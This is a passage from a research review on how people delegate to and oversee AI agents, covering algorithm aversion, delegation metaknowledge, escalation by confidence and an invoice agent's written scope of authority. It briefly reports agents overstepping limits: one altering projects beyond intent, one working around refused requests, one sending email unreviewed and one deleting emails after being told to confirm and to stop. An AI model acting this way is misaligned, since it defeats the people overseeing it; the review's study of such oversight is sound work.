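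A firm can make more errors visible by having someone regularly look at the product as a user would. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system with 4,286 automated tests. Most of its silent failures occurred while the tests were passing, and the most productive way to find them was for a person to look at the product this way, which the team made a weekly half-hour exercise. The comparison favours the person because the collection consists of failures the tests had missed, but it does show that a person looking for half an hour can find failures that thousands of tests miss.

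Making the agent's mistakes more visible brings back the risk of aversion. Showing the clerk her own error rate beside the agent's may not remove that risk, since people in the 2015 study who saw both the human and model forecasts had much the same comparison and still rejected the model.

### Disagreement without feedback

At work, people often see that software disagrees with them long before they learn who was right, if they ever do. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 432 employees. Greater conflict between an AI's recommendation and a person's judgment increased cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that clash. The dissonance reduced people's motivation, including their epistemic motivation (roughly, their willingness to work to understand the matter), and increased their aversion to the AI. Conflict caused more dissonance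 when people saw the AI as a competitor and when the decision was critical.

Such a conflict is a different cause from a visible error, and it can occur even when the software is right. It matters for oversight because disagreement is a good reason to look into a case, yet the experiment suggests that people may become less inclined to do so. The conflict will also arise with an LLM agent whenever the overseer's own view differs from the agent's. A clerk who never forms an opinion about an invoice won't feel the conflict, but she also won't have it as a sign that something may be wrong. Employees who think the agent is there to replace them would presumably feel the conflict most.

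### A small power to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) next looked for a way to make people accept imperfect software. In their experiments, people forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test. They knew that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose between using the model and relying entirely on themselves. The researchers varied whether and how people could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

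| Experiment | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (288 people in all) | nothing | 32% |
| | change 10 of the 20 freely | 73% |
| | adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second (816 people) | nothing | 47% |
| | adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

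People in a fourth group in the first experiment saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, so they were not asked to choose whether to use the model. Among those who did choose, the amount of control mattered surprisingly little. Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles is a trivial change to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. Those who could adjust by ten moved the forecasts by only five on average.

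The effect also lasted after people saw the results. In a third experiment, 818 people submitted ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way. Of the people who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose the model alone for the second, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. However, the people who had to accept the model's forecasts hadn't made any themselves, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate their own might be.

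People want control whether a forecast comes from software or from another person. When the forecasts came from another participant, letting people adjust them by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. For the algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%.

Replications mostly support the finding that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people forecast bicycle rentals. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Explaining how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9% chose it with the explanation and 60.2% without). Another replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova,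 2023), only partly confirmed the finding.

### Other ways to reduce aversion

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on interventions against algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23), but changing the setting in which people deal with the algorithm worked better (0.55). The paper's suggestions for further tests include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

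A label can also help. In the five studies of *Preventing algorithm aversion*, with 1,167 participants, people made more use of algorithms labelled "learning". This fits a 2015 finding that participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes. But none of these measures makes the software more accurate. A firm that put the label on an agent that doesn't learn from its mistakes would win acceptance by misleading people.

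Aversion may also fade by itself. One explanation is that people start with an unconscious prejudice against AI and rely on that prejudice less as they learn how the software performs. In the 2015 experiments, however, seeing the model perform put people off. These accounts can both be true if people's reactions depend on what they expected. Someone who expected near-perfect forecasts will be disappointed, while someone who was wary may be pleasantly surprised. With an agent, either change depends on the overseer getting informative evidence about its performance. An overseer who hears no complaints for months may become more comfortable with the agent without learning much about how well it performs.

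### Acceptance and oversight are different goals

These interventions are meant to get people to use software. Even when they work, they may not help people catch the software's mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight.

In the 2016 experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts produced better forecasts than people who couldn't. This was because more of them used the model instead of their own, worse forecasts, not because they corrected it skilfully. In the first round of the third experiment, where nobody could refuse the model, people who could change its forecasts freely did significantly worse than people who couldn't change them. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to ten percentiles did about as well as the model.

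A firm that has already installed an invoice agent already has the benefit of accepting the software, so letting its clerk adjust payments will improve the results only if her adjustments are good. Whether experts' overrides are usually good is a separate question.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) measured acceptance and accuracy in the same experiment. Its 292 participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. When participants couldn't adjust the algorithm's forecasts, they chose it 66% of the time. Being able to adjust them raised that share by seven percentage points and made people more confident in the results, but it also increased the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

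People were also less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors. They adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest, and when they did adjust, they changed the worst forecasts by less. They had the same information as the algorithm and no feedback, so even careful people would have had little chance of telling which forecasts were badly wrong. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has the same problem.

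Limits on adjustment sharpen the conflict between the two goals. If people can change a forecast by only two percentiles, they can't do much damage to a good one, but they also can't fix one that is off by 26, and overseers are there largely to fix errors of that size. The clerk's equivalent might be permission to edit a payment's reference line or delay the payment by a day. That could make her feel involved, but she still couldn't stop a payment to a fraudster.

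The effect on acceptance probably carries over to LLM agents when people can choose whether to use them, because people would still want some control. The benefit to oversight is untested, since none of these experiments had people supervise an agent. A firm could test it by planting errors among the agent's proposed payments and counting how many the clerk stops and how many correct payments she wrongly changes or blocks. Asking her whether she feels in control would not measure how well she oversees the agent.

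## Can people tell which tasks to hand over?

People willing to use software still have to decide which tasks to give it. A clerk might welcome an invoice agent and then hand it the wrong invoices. Choosing well depends on metaknowledge, a person's knowledge of which tasks they can do correctly themselves. In experiments, people often have too little of it, especially on hard tasks.

### What good delegation can achieve

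Dividing tasks between a person and software can work better than giving them all to the better of the two, provided that they fail on different tasks. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace this benefit, called complementarity, to two sources. One is different information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the software has only the scan. The other is different ways of processing the same information. For instance, software can pick up tiny variations in data, while people can learn some tasks from a few attempts.

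Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 tasks right, an AI would get 80 right, and their errors are independent. With perfect metaknowledge, the person knows which 70 tasks she would get right, so she keeps those and hands over the other 30. The AI gets 80% of those 30 right, which adds 24 for a total of 94.

With no metaknowledge, she might keep 60 tasks chosen at random. She gets 42 of them right, and the AI gets 32 of the other 40, for a total of 74. That is six fewer than if she had handed over everything.

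Most people fall somewhere in between. In this example, the pair beats the AI alone only if she gets right more than 80% of the tasks she keeps, so picking them slightly better than chance is not enough. If she gets 85% of her 60 right, the pair gets 83 right in total.

### Delegation in both directions

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared people who could delegate to an AI with an AI that could delegate to people. The two main studies in the working paper had 902 participants, recruited on an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels illustrated with example pictures and earning five cents for each correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition program.

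In the first study, 149 people worked alone. Another 154 knew how accurate the AI was overall and could hand it any image without seeing its answer.

For the reverse arrangement, 146 people classified all the images, and the researchers afterwards combined each person's answers with the AI's. The AI gives its best label a score that can be read as its chance of being right. The researchers used the person's answer when that score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the AI's answer otherwise.

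| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did slightly better than people who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, it did ten percentage points better than it did alone. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI would have by itself, so even people who were poor at the task usually helped.

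The best possible division would have reached about 93.5% if people's errors had been independent of the AI's. The actual figure was 89.9%, which means that people and the AI had trouble with some of the same images. Complementarity was therefore smaller than in the worked example, but still large enough to be useful.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because the researchers gave the AI a good delegation rule but left people to come up with their own.

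### Weak metaknowledge or aversion?

The second study also tested a rule for delegating. All 453 participants could delegate, and they rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to delegate. Fügener and colleagues advised a second group to hand over every image rated below 4, and for a third group the program handed over those images automatically.

People took the advice and delegated 34% of images, compared with 13% in the group without a rule. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, and to 77.5% when the program enforced the rule. With a sensible rule, people matched the accuracy of the AI alone but did not exceed it.

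Fügener and colleagues conclude that the main problem was weak metaknowledge, not algorithm aversion. Averse people would have resisted the advice, but these people more than doubled their delegation. With or without a rule, they delegated more of the images they felt unsure about. That was a reasonable strategy, but their certainty didn't reliably reflect difficulty on hard images. Among images that at least 70% of people working alone had classified correctly, people were more certain about the easier ones and delegated them less. Among the 41 harder images, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty.

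This is mostly convincing, but people did have some sense of their abilities. In the group without a rule, accuracy on the images people kept rose from 43% at the lowest certainty to 87% at the highest. Hard images showed no pattern when averaged across everyone, but that average could hide individuals who know exactly which dog breeds they can recognise.

People also showed some signs of reluctance to delegate. They tended to report more certainty when a low rating meant that the program would take over the image. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have been exaggerating to keep control. This fits the earlier finding that people are more willing to use a model they can adjust.

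A further experiment with 289 people tested whether feedback would help. Showing them the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image did not significantly change delegation (12.4%, against 12.0% without feedback) or accuracy (54.4% against 53.4%). But accuracy was far lower than in the earlier studies, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to people working less carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic. Feedback might still help people who are trying harder.

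### Experts and explanations

Experts can be overconfident too. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German real estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 10% of the actual price. The agents randomly assigned to see no explanation of the AI's predictions expected to get 54% right but got 11%.

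The rest first saw how the AI generally used features such as living space and year of construction. They expected to get 44% right and got 14%, so the average gap between confidence and performance shrank from 43 to 29 percentage points. Their pricing had not improved significantly, but they judged it more realistically and delegated more often and more effectively. These results and a second experiment on 200 finance and insurance professionals suggest that explanations help mainly when the AI's logic differs from people's own and makes them doubt their reasoning. If the AI has learned a spurious pattern, its explanation could therefore make people doubt a sound judgment.

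Von Zahn and colleagues distinguish two parts of metaknowledge. Calibration, which helps people decide how much to hand over, is whether their confidence matches their overall success rate. Resolution, which helps them decide which tasks to hand over, is whether they are more confident about the cases they get right than about those they get wrong. A loan officer who expects to judge two out of three applicants correctly, and does, is well calibrated. But if she is least confident about an applicant she judged correctly, her resolution is poor and she will delegate the wrong case.

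### Information about the AI

People deciding whether to delegate a task to software also need to know how good the software is. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues examined two kinds of information, again with 100 images per person. Some people saw the AI's estimated chance of being right before deciding whether to delegate, some learned afterwards whether it had been right, and others got both or neither.

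| Information shown | Share of images delegated |
|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% |
| Outcome only | 17.5% |
| Certainty only | 25.0% |
| Both | 29.2% |

These shares follow from a regression in the supplement to *Enhancing AI Use*. Showing people only the AI's stated certainty or only the outcomes had no effect on joint performance or made it worse. Seeing only the outcomes made people delegate less, much as people in the 2015 experiments became less willing to use a model after watching it fail. When people saw both, they delegated more often and chose better which images to delegate. Taudien and colleagues explain that the AI's certainty gives people an expectation for each image, which the outcome then confirms or contradicts. The extra benefit of combining the two was statistically significant only in the second half of the images, which suggests that people needed practice to learn what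 the AI's certainty meant.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people information about the task as well as the AI. Their 240 participants judged whether each of 12 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. Some could look up how income varied with these attributes, some could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each attribute, and some could look up both. Neither kind of information made a significant difference alone, but together they raised the joint accuracy of the participants and the AI by 7.2 percentage points.

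People given both the income data and the AI's accuracy figures did not delegate significantly more than people given neither, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing better which cases to delegate. One plausible reason is that the income data helped people judge their own ability and the accuracy figures helped them judge the AI's, and a good choice requires both. People who had only the income data felt more capable and delegated least, while people who had only the accuracy figures delegated most.

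It also helps when people can predict an agent's failures. In the question-answering games in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people and AI agents achieved more together than separately, even though the agents outperformed the human teams. But the questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI, and an agent's mistakes at work may be harder to predict.

A confidence score next to each of the invoice agent's payments would therefore probably not help the clerk much at first. She would also need to learn how often payments with a given score were correct and how well she handles such invoices herself.

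### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People may also have to choose how much of a task to hand over. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players had different private values for the colours, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. As an adviser, the model suggested a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. Players could refuse the help on any turn.

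When asked which they would want in future, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But groups did best with the delegate. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate added about eight percentage points, while access to the coach added three and access to the adviser less than one.

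Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people filtering out good proposals. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it. Only about 30% of the coach's users changed their offers after hearing its comments.

Two things weaken this evidence that people chose badly. The delegate's benefit to groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). Players also had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten of them to respond. That left less time to consider the adviser's or coach's suggestions, whereas the delegate simply acted.

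It is even less clear that the delegate was the best choice for individuals. They gained only slightly from having access to it, and the gain was not statistically significant. In games with the delegate, players who never used it to make offers ended up with slightly more of the possible gains than those who did (21.8% against 20.1%). Those who never used it may have been better bargainers to begin with, but someone who prefers to keep control while others delegate isn't obviously making a mistake. Players also didn't know how good the model was, because the instructions deliberately left that out. Their behaviour was less one-sided than their stated preferences. They used the adviser for 55% of their offers and the delegate for 49%.

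### Software designed for delegation

The most accurate software isn't always the best to delegate to. Suppose half of a clerk's work is ordinary invoices, of which she gets 85% right, and half is disputed deliveries, of which she gets 95% right. Agent A gets 88% of the invoices and 92% of the disputes right, and agent B gets 97% and 60%. Working alone, A averages 90% and B averages 78.5%. But if the clerk keeps the disputes and delegates the invoices, she and A together get 91.5% right, while she and B get 96%.

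Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study this problem mathematically. They define a delegate as an AI agent that acts without a person reviewing its choice. In their model, the person and the software each see only some features of a case. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she delegates the whole category if she expects the software to do better there on average. Otherwise she keeps all of it. The designer should therefore make the software good at the categories people will actually hand over, even if it does worse on others. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, though efficient methods exist for several broad classes of problem. In simulations, repeatedly adapting the software to the cases where people used it often worked quite well but didn't always find the best design.

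The model assumes that people know how well they and the software perform in each category. In the example, agent B is the better choice only if the clerk knows to keep the disputes. If she hands everything to B, accuracy falls to 78.5%, well below what A would have achieved. People therefore need to know more to use a specialised agent well.

Metaknowledge also helps people choose which tasks to delegate only when they can tell those tasks apart. If a genuine message about a supplier's new bank account and a fraudulent one look identical to a clerk, she can't keep one and delegate the other, however well she knows her own abilities.

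### When delegating because one is unsure is dangerous

Weak metaknowledge should also affect how people delegate to LLM agents, because it is a limitation of the person rather than the software. A clerk who switches from an image classifier to an agent doesn't become better at knowing which supplier disputes she can judge correctly. Misjudging her own ability may even matter more with an agent, because people often give agents standing instructions. Wrongly delegating a single image affects only that image, but if she wrongly delegates a type of dispute, the agent will handle every such dispute until someone changes the instruction.

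The rule for using metaknowledge is less safe with agents. Fügener and colleagues recommend that people do a task themselves when they are certain and delegate it when they are unsure. They point out that delegating a task the person would fail cannot reduce performance, which is true of their images because every image needed a label and all wrong labels counted equally.

Neither condition holds for the invoice agent. Suppose the clerk holds a payment whenever she doubts a supplier's new bank details. She is wrong to do so half the time, and each needless delay costs €20, so holding payments costs an average of €10 per case. The agent makes the right decision 98% of the time but loses €4,000 when it is wrong, an average loss of €80 per case. Delegating would be eight times as expensive even though the agent is right far more often. The clerk can also phone the supplier, an option the people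 labelling images didn't have.

People are also often unsure of a task because they lack the knowledge to check it. A manager who can't read Polish can't tell whether an agent has read a Polish contract correctly. Zhao (2025), in *Role of Human Expertise in Influencing Human-AI Delegation and Task Performance*, found that novices benefited more than experts from delegating to AI when the environment was fairly predictable, but lost more when it was uncertain. Zhao and Gao (2025), in *Experts, Novices, and AI*, report from a portfolio management experiment that expertise in the task helps people delegate effectively, so the people with the most reason to delegate may be the least able to do it well.

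Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. The clerk may find it hard to work out why a supplier's account doesn't balance, but easy to confirm that the agent's corrected figures add up. The rule "delegate when unsure" therefore applies to agents provided someone can check the result before it does harm, or any harm is easy to undo. These experiments asked people how well they could do a task, but whether people know which of an agent's errors they would notice remains untested.

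### Letting the software decide when to ask

Since the AI delegated better than people did, a firm might let the invoice agent decide which cases to escalate to the clerk. Whether that works depends on whether the agent's confidence, like a person's, is well calibrated and distinguishes the cases it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. In Fügener and colleagues' first study, the AI's confidence scores implied that it would get 76.9 of the 100 images right, and it got 77, so its calibration was nearly perfect. The scores must also have distinguished fairly well between images, or delegating the low-scoring ones would have helped little.

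The AI's confidence estimates don't have to be perfect for delegation to help. When Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, but delegating to people still raised accuracy by as much as nine percentage points. They found the best confidence cut-off by trying many on the same data, which overstates the gain, but delegating with any cut-off below 0.95 was more accurate than either people or the AI working alone.

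An agent also has to consider what an error would cost. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats escalation by language models in this way, weighing confidence against explicit costs. Suppose asking the clerk takes €5 of her time, she always gives the right answer, and a wrong payment loses €4,000. The agent should ask whenever

(1 − *p*) × €4,000 > €5

where *p* is its chance of being right. It should therefore ask unless it is more than 99.875% sure. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence will go ahead, with an expected loss of €4. If it is actually right in only 97% of such cases, the expected loss is €120. When errors are expensive, a small amount of overconfidence is enough to stop an agent asking when it should.

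According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that retrieve evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident because the results are noisy. The paper proposes training that rewards agents for calibration as well as accuracy. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps estimating whether it will succeed and hands over to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that the method's success depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, and in its simulations the method fails when calibration is poor.

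The agent's confidence also has to cover whatever could make its action a mistake. An image classifier only estimates whether one label is correct, but the invoice agent might be justifiably certain that an invoice matches an order while having no good estimate of whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. A fraudster will try to make the request look routine, so the agent may be especially confident in cases where it should ask. An agent that hasn't noticed a tool failure also has no reason to ask. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which suggests some sensitivity to difficulty but doesn't show that an agent would recognise a simple-looking task as dangerous.

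The person who receives a case has to be able to deal with it. In the study by Fügener and colleagues, participants saw the same photograph as the AI and had classified all 100, including the easy ones. A clerk who gets only the agent's difficult cases may see each one halfway through, described in the agent's words. More encouragingly, a study by Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so, according to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025).

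Letting software delegate thus has the same advantage with LLM agents if their confidence is well calibrated, is higher for good actions than for bad ones, and accounts for the consequences of the action as well as the step at hand. A firm would be safer requiring the clerk's approval for changes to bank details, however confident the agent is.

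## Where do people set the limits of what software may do?

Requiring a clerk to approve changes to bank details limits one action in a job that the agent otherwise does alone. Researchers began with the broader question of what makes people willing to hand over a whole task. In *Delegating to software agents* (1997), Lewis and Milewski warned that people find delegating difficult and often avoid it, so designers of software agents should learn from research on both management and human factors. According to a later paper's summary, they also suggested that people may not want to delegate when they have little trust or confidence, or when automating the task is unnecessary or adds nothing useful.

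### Features of the task

That later paper, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* by Lubars and Tan (2019), measured four influences: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and the person's trust in the software. The survey covered 100 tasks, from diagnosing flu to reading a child a bedtime story. Each participant saw one task and rated statements about it, such as whether failure would do serious harm. They then chose among four arrangements: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything.

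Half the surveys were about doing the task oneself, and half were about having someone else, such as a doctor, do it. The table shows how some of the ratings correlated with wanting more AI involvement, based on 992 responses. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Rating | Doing it oneself | Having someone else do it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can do the task reliably | 0.52 | 0.59 |
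| The AI will protect my interests and values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The task needs social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| The task needs creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Failure would do serious harm | not significant | not significant |
| I would enjoy the task or find it meaningful | not significant | not asked |

Trust predicted people's choices best. Nothing that measured risk or motivation was significant once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

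The result for trust is less informative than it looks, because saying that the AI would do a task reliably is almost the same as saying that you would let it do the task. Even the highest correlation leaves about 65% of the variation in choices unexplained. People also disagreed a great deal about the same tasks. Two of the most contentious tasks were cleaning your house and breaking up with your partner.

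Risk mattered surprisingly little. One reason may be that people rated whole tasks, while the danger often lies in a single step. For example, people were on average happy for an AI to take the lead in scheduling an important business meeting, even though it might invite the wrong client.

Risk might also matter only when trust is low. Lubars and Tan expected risk and trust to interact but had too little data to test this. Strunk, Banh and colleagues (2024), in *To Delegate or Not to Delegate?*, derived six factors from 26 articles and related them to the level of delegation and to attributes of the person, the software and the task. They concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to how these influences depend on one another.

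### Partial delegation

The level of delegation matters because people rarely want to hand over everything. In Lubars and Tan's survey, people most often preferred to lead and have the AI assist. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating closest to full automation. In *From Whether to How Much*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 272 people about 23 everyday scenarios, and they chose partial delegation most often.

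Partial delegation here means anything between keeping control of a task and transferring it completely. The software might do half the steps, do all of them and wait for approval, or act alone within a spending limit, and each arrangement would give an overseer a different job. The finding is good evidence that people don't see delegation as all or nothing, but it reveals little about which actions they would keep for themselves.

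In *The Buck Stops There*, Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) asked 94 graduate business students to imagine software that would book their travel to job interviews. The students were more willing to delegate if the software needed their approval before completing a booking. This fits the later finding that people are more willing to use a forecasting model if they can adjust its output.

People who felt more accountable for the result were also more willing to delegate, though Stout and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that these people may have seen the software as something to blame if the trip went wrong. An approval step would presumably weaken that excuse, so the two reasons for delegating may conflict.

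### From tasks to actions

With an agent, we can infer much less from the delegated task about what the software may do. *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that a short instruction also gives the agent considerable discretion over how to do the task. Two people might both ask an agent to fix a program, but only one might be willing to let it delete files along the way.

Older permission systems don't fit AI agents well. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain that granting permissions when an app is installed depends on knowing in advance what the app will need. An agent's needs emerge as it works, and asking the user about each one leads to approval fatigue. In their study, 205 people decided what data an agent could share in imagined situations, and they commonly allowed too much or too little.

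In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98% said they were more likely to grant a request if it was read-only, and 81% if the access was clearly bounded. But 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

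Many respondents also had absolute limits. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56% said they would never grant full administrator rights. These answers probably overstate how firm the limits are. An agent that processes invoices has to read email, and respondents may have been thinking of their own inboxes when they ruled out email access.

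Practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action. One interviewee relied on backups so that deletions could be reversed. A single rule for all deletions would treat reversible ones the same as permanent ones.

Permissions can't fully express what a person wants, either. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed. When another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore distinguish between refusing an action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out a whole approach, such as anything that requires the password.

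### Delegation regret

Even when an agent does a job well, people can be unhappy that it acted beyond what they would have authorised. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student first.

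On a five-point scale, students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking.

Importance alone doesn't explain the difference. Students had the least desire for the agent to ask first in the task with the highest stakes, which was to identify the right version of a graded assignment and check that nothing was missing. They could check the agent's answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want confirmation when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, though they acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways too. For example, students rated the email the least successful result, which may explain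 some of the lost trust but hardly explains why they all objected to the missing preview.

Whether the agent overstepped is debatable, since its task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the draft. The students' permission seems to have included a condition that they hadn't stated, and perhaps hadn't thought of until the email was sent. An agent that followed its instructions literally could not have taken that condition into account.

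*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes Delegated Agency Theory, which centres on delegation fidelity, or how closely users think an agent's behaviour matched the "contract" they believe they set. The contract covers goals, constraints, permissions and remedies. According to the theory, fidelity depends on how well the contract is specified, whether the software suits the situation, whether the user can see what it does, and how easily they can recover from a mistake.

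This explains why a good result may not satisfy the person who asked for it. But delegation fidelity is a perception, so an agent could score perfectly if nobody noticed it overstepping. The theory includes a proposed index of delegation quality, which future studies would have to validate. To oversee an agent, a firm would also need to write down limits beforehand and compare the agent's actions with them.

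### The invoice agent's scope of authority

Suppose the manufacturer tells its invoice agent, "Pay our suppliers' invoices on time." That leaves nearly every limit unstated. A written scope of authority might look like this:

| Authority | Actions |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, match invoices to orders, draft replies |
| Allowed up to a limit | Pay matched invoices of up to €5,000 each and €30,000 a day in total, to accounts already on file |
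| Allowed only after asking | Make larger payments, change a supplier's bank details, tell a supplier that the firm disputes an invoice |
| Forbidden | Create or edit purchase orders, delete payment records, change its own limits |

The daily limit matters because many small payments can add up to a large loss. Suppose the agent normally pays 40 invoices a day averaging €600, or €24,000 in total. With only the limit of €5,000 per invoice, 40 fraudulent or mistaken payments could cost €200,000 in a day. The daily limit caps that loss at €30,000 and leaves room for the usual payments.

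Suppose a €3,000 invoice is due today, but the warehouse forgot to create a purchase order. Under the one-line instruction, the agent could create the order itself, match the invoice to it and pay on time. Each step would help carry out the instruction, and the amount is below the limit. But the firm requires a purchase order to show that an employee wanted the goods, and an order created by the agent wouldn't show that.

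The table forbids the agent from creating the order, but the agent might then ask the warehouse to create one for every unmatched invoice. A busy employee might agree without checking whether the goods were ever ordered. The firm should also state the purpose of the rule, which is that the agent may pay only for goods that an employee has independently ordered. The agent should ask before taking any action not in the table.

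An agent might not follow limits written into its instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how an agent started deleting a safety researcher's emails after she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when told to stop. The manufacturer could instead have its payment system reject any payment over €5,000 that the clerk hasn't approved, whatever the agent decides.

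Limits on broad kinds of action are harder to enforce because whatever enforces them has to recognise each kind. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete things. When Yan simulated rules forbidding each kind of action, the model missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Stated limits and actual decisions

Yan also tested whether people benefit from setting their own limits. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending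 money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. The difference between the rule-writers and the group with the automated reviewer could be due to chance. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two thirds of them.

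"Ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise. Every action involving private information went beyond the task, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. Keeping their options open was reasonable, since they didn't know what the agent would do, but it weakened their protection, and they still reported feeling highly in control. People's sense that an agent kept to their limits is therefore poor evidence that it did. Requiring the invoice agent to ask before changing bank details likewise protects the firm only if the clerk refuses the fraudulent changes.

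The preference for graded limits should carry over to LLM agents. People seem to want software's help and a say over the actions that worry them, and they have at least as much reason to want both with agents. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study and the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study had used agents, and they wanted different limits for different actions.

No study has tested whether people keep to their stated limits under time pressure. People rating imaginary scenarios have no deadline, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do at work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. A clerk who sets a €5,000 limit in a quiet week might raise it to €20,000 to clear a year-end backlog and never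 lower it.

Time pressure could also distort limits that software learns from people's behaviour. Wu and colleagues built a model that used people's earlier choices, among other information, to predict their data-sharing decisions with 85% accuracy. They propose using such predictions to grant permissions automatically. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than what people want. A system that learned from approvals the clerk gave in a hurry could keep granting the same requests when she had time to check them.

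## Do expert overrides improve on the software?

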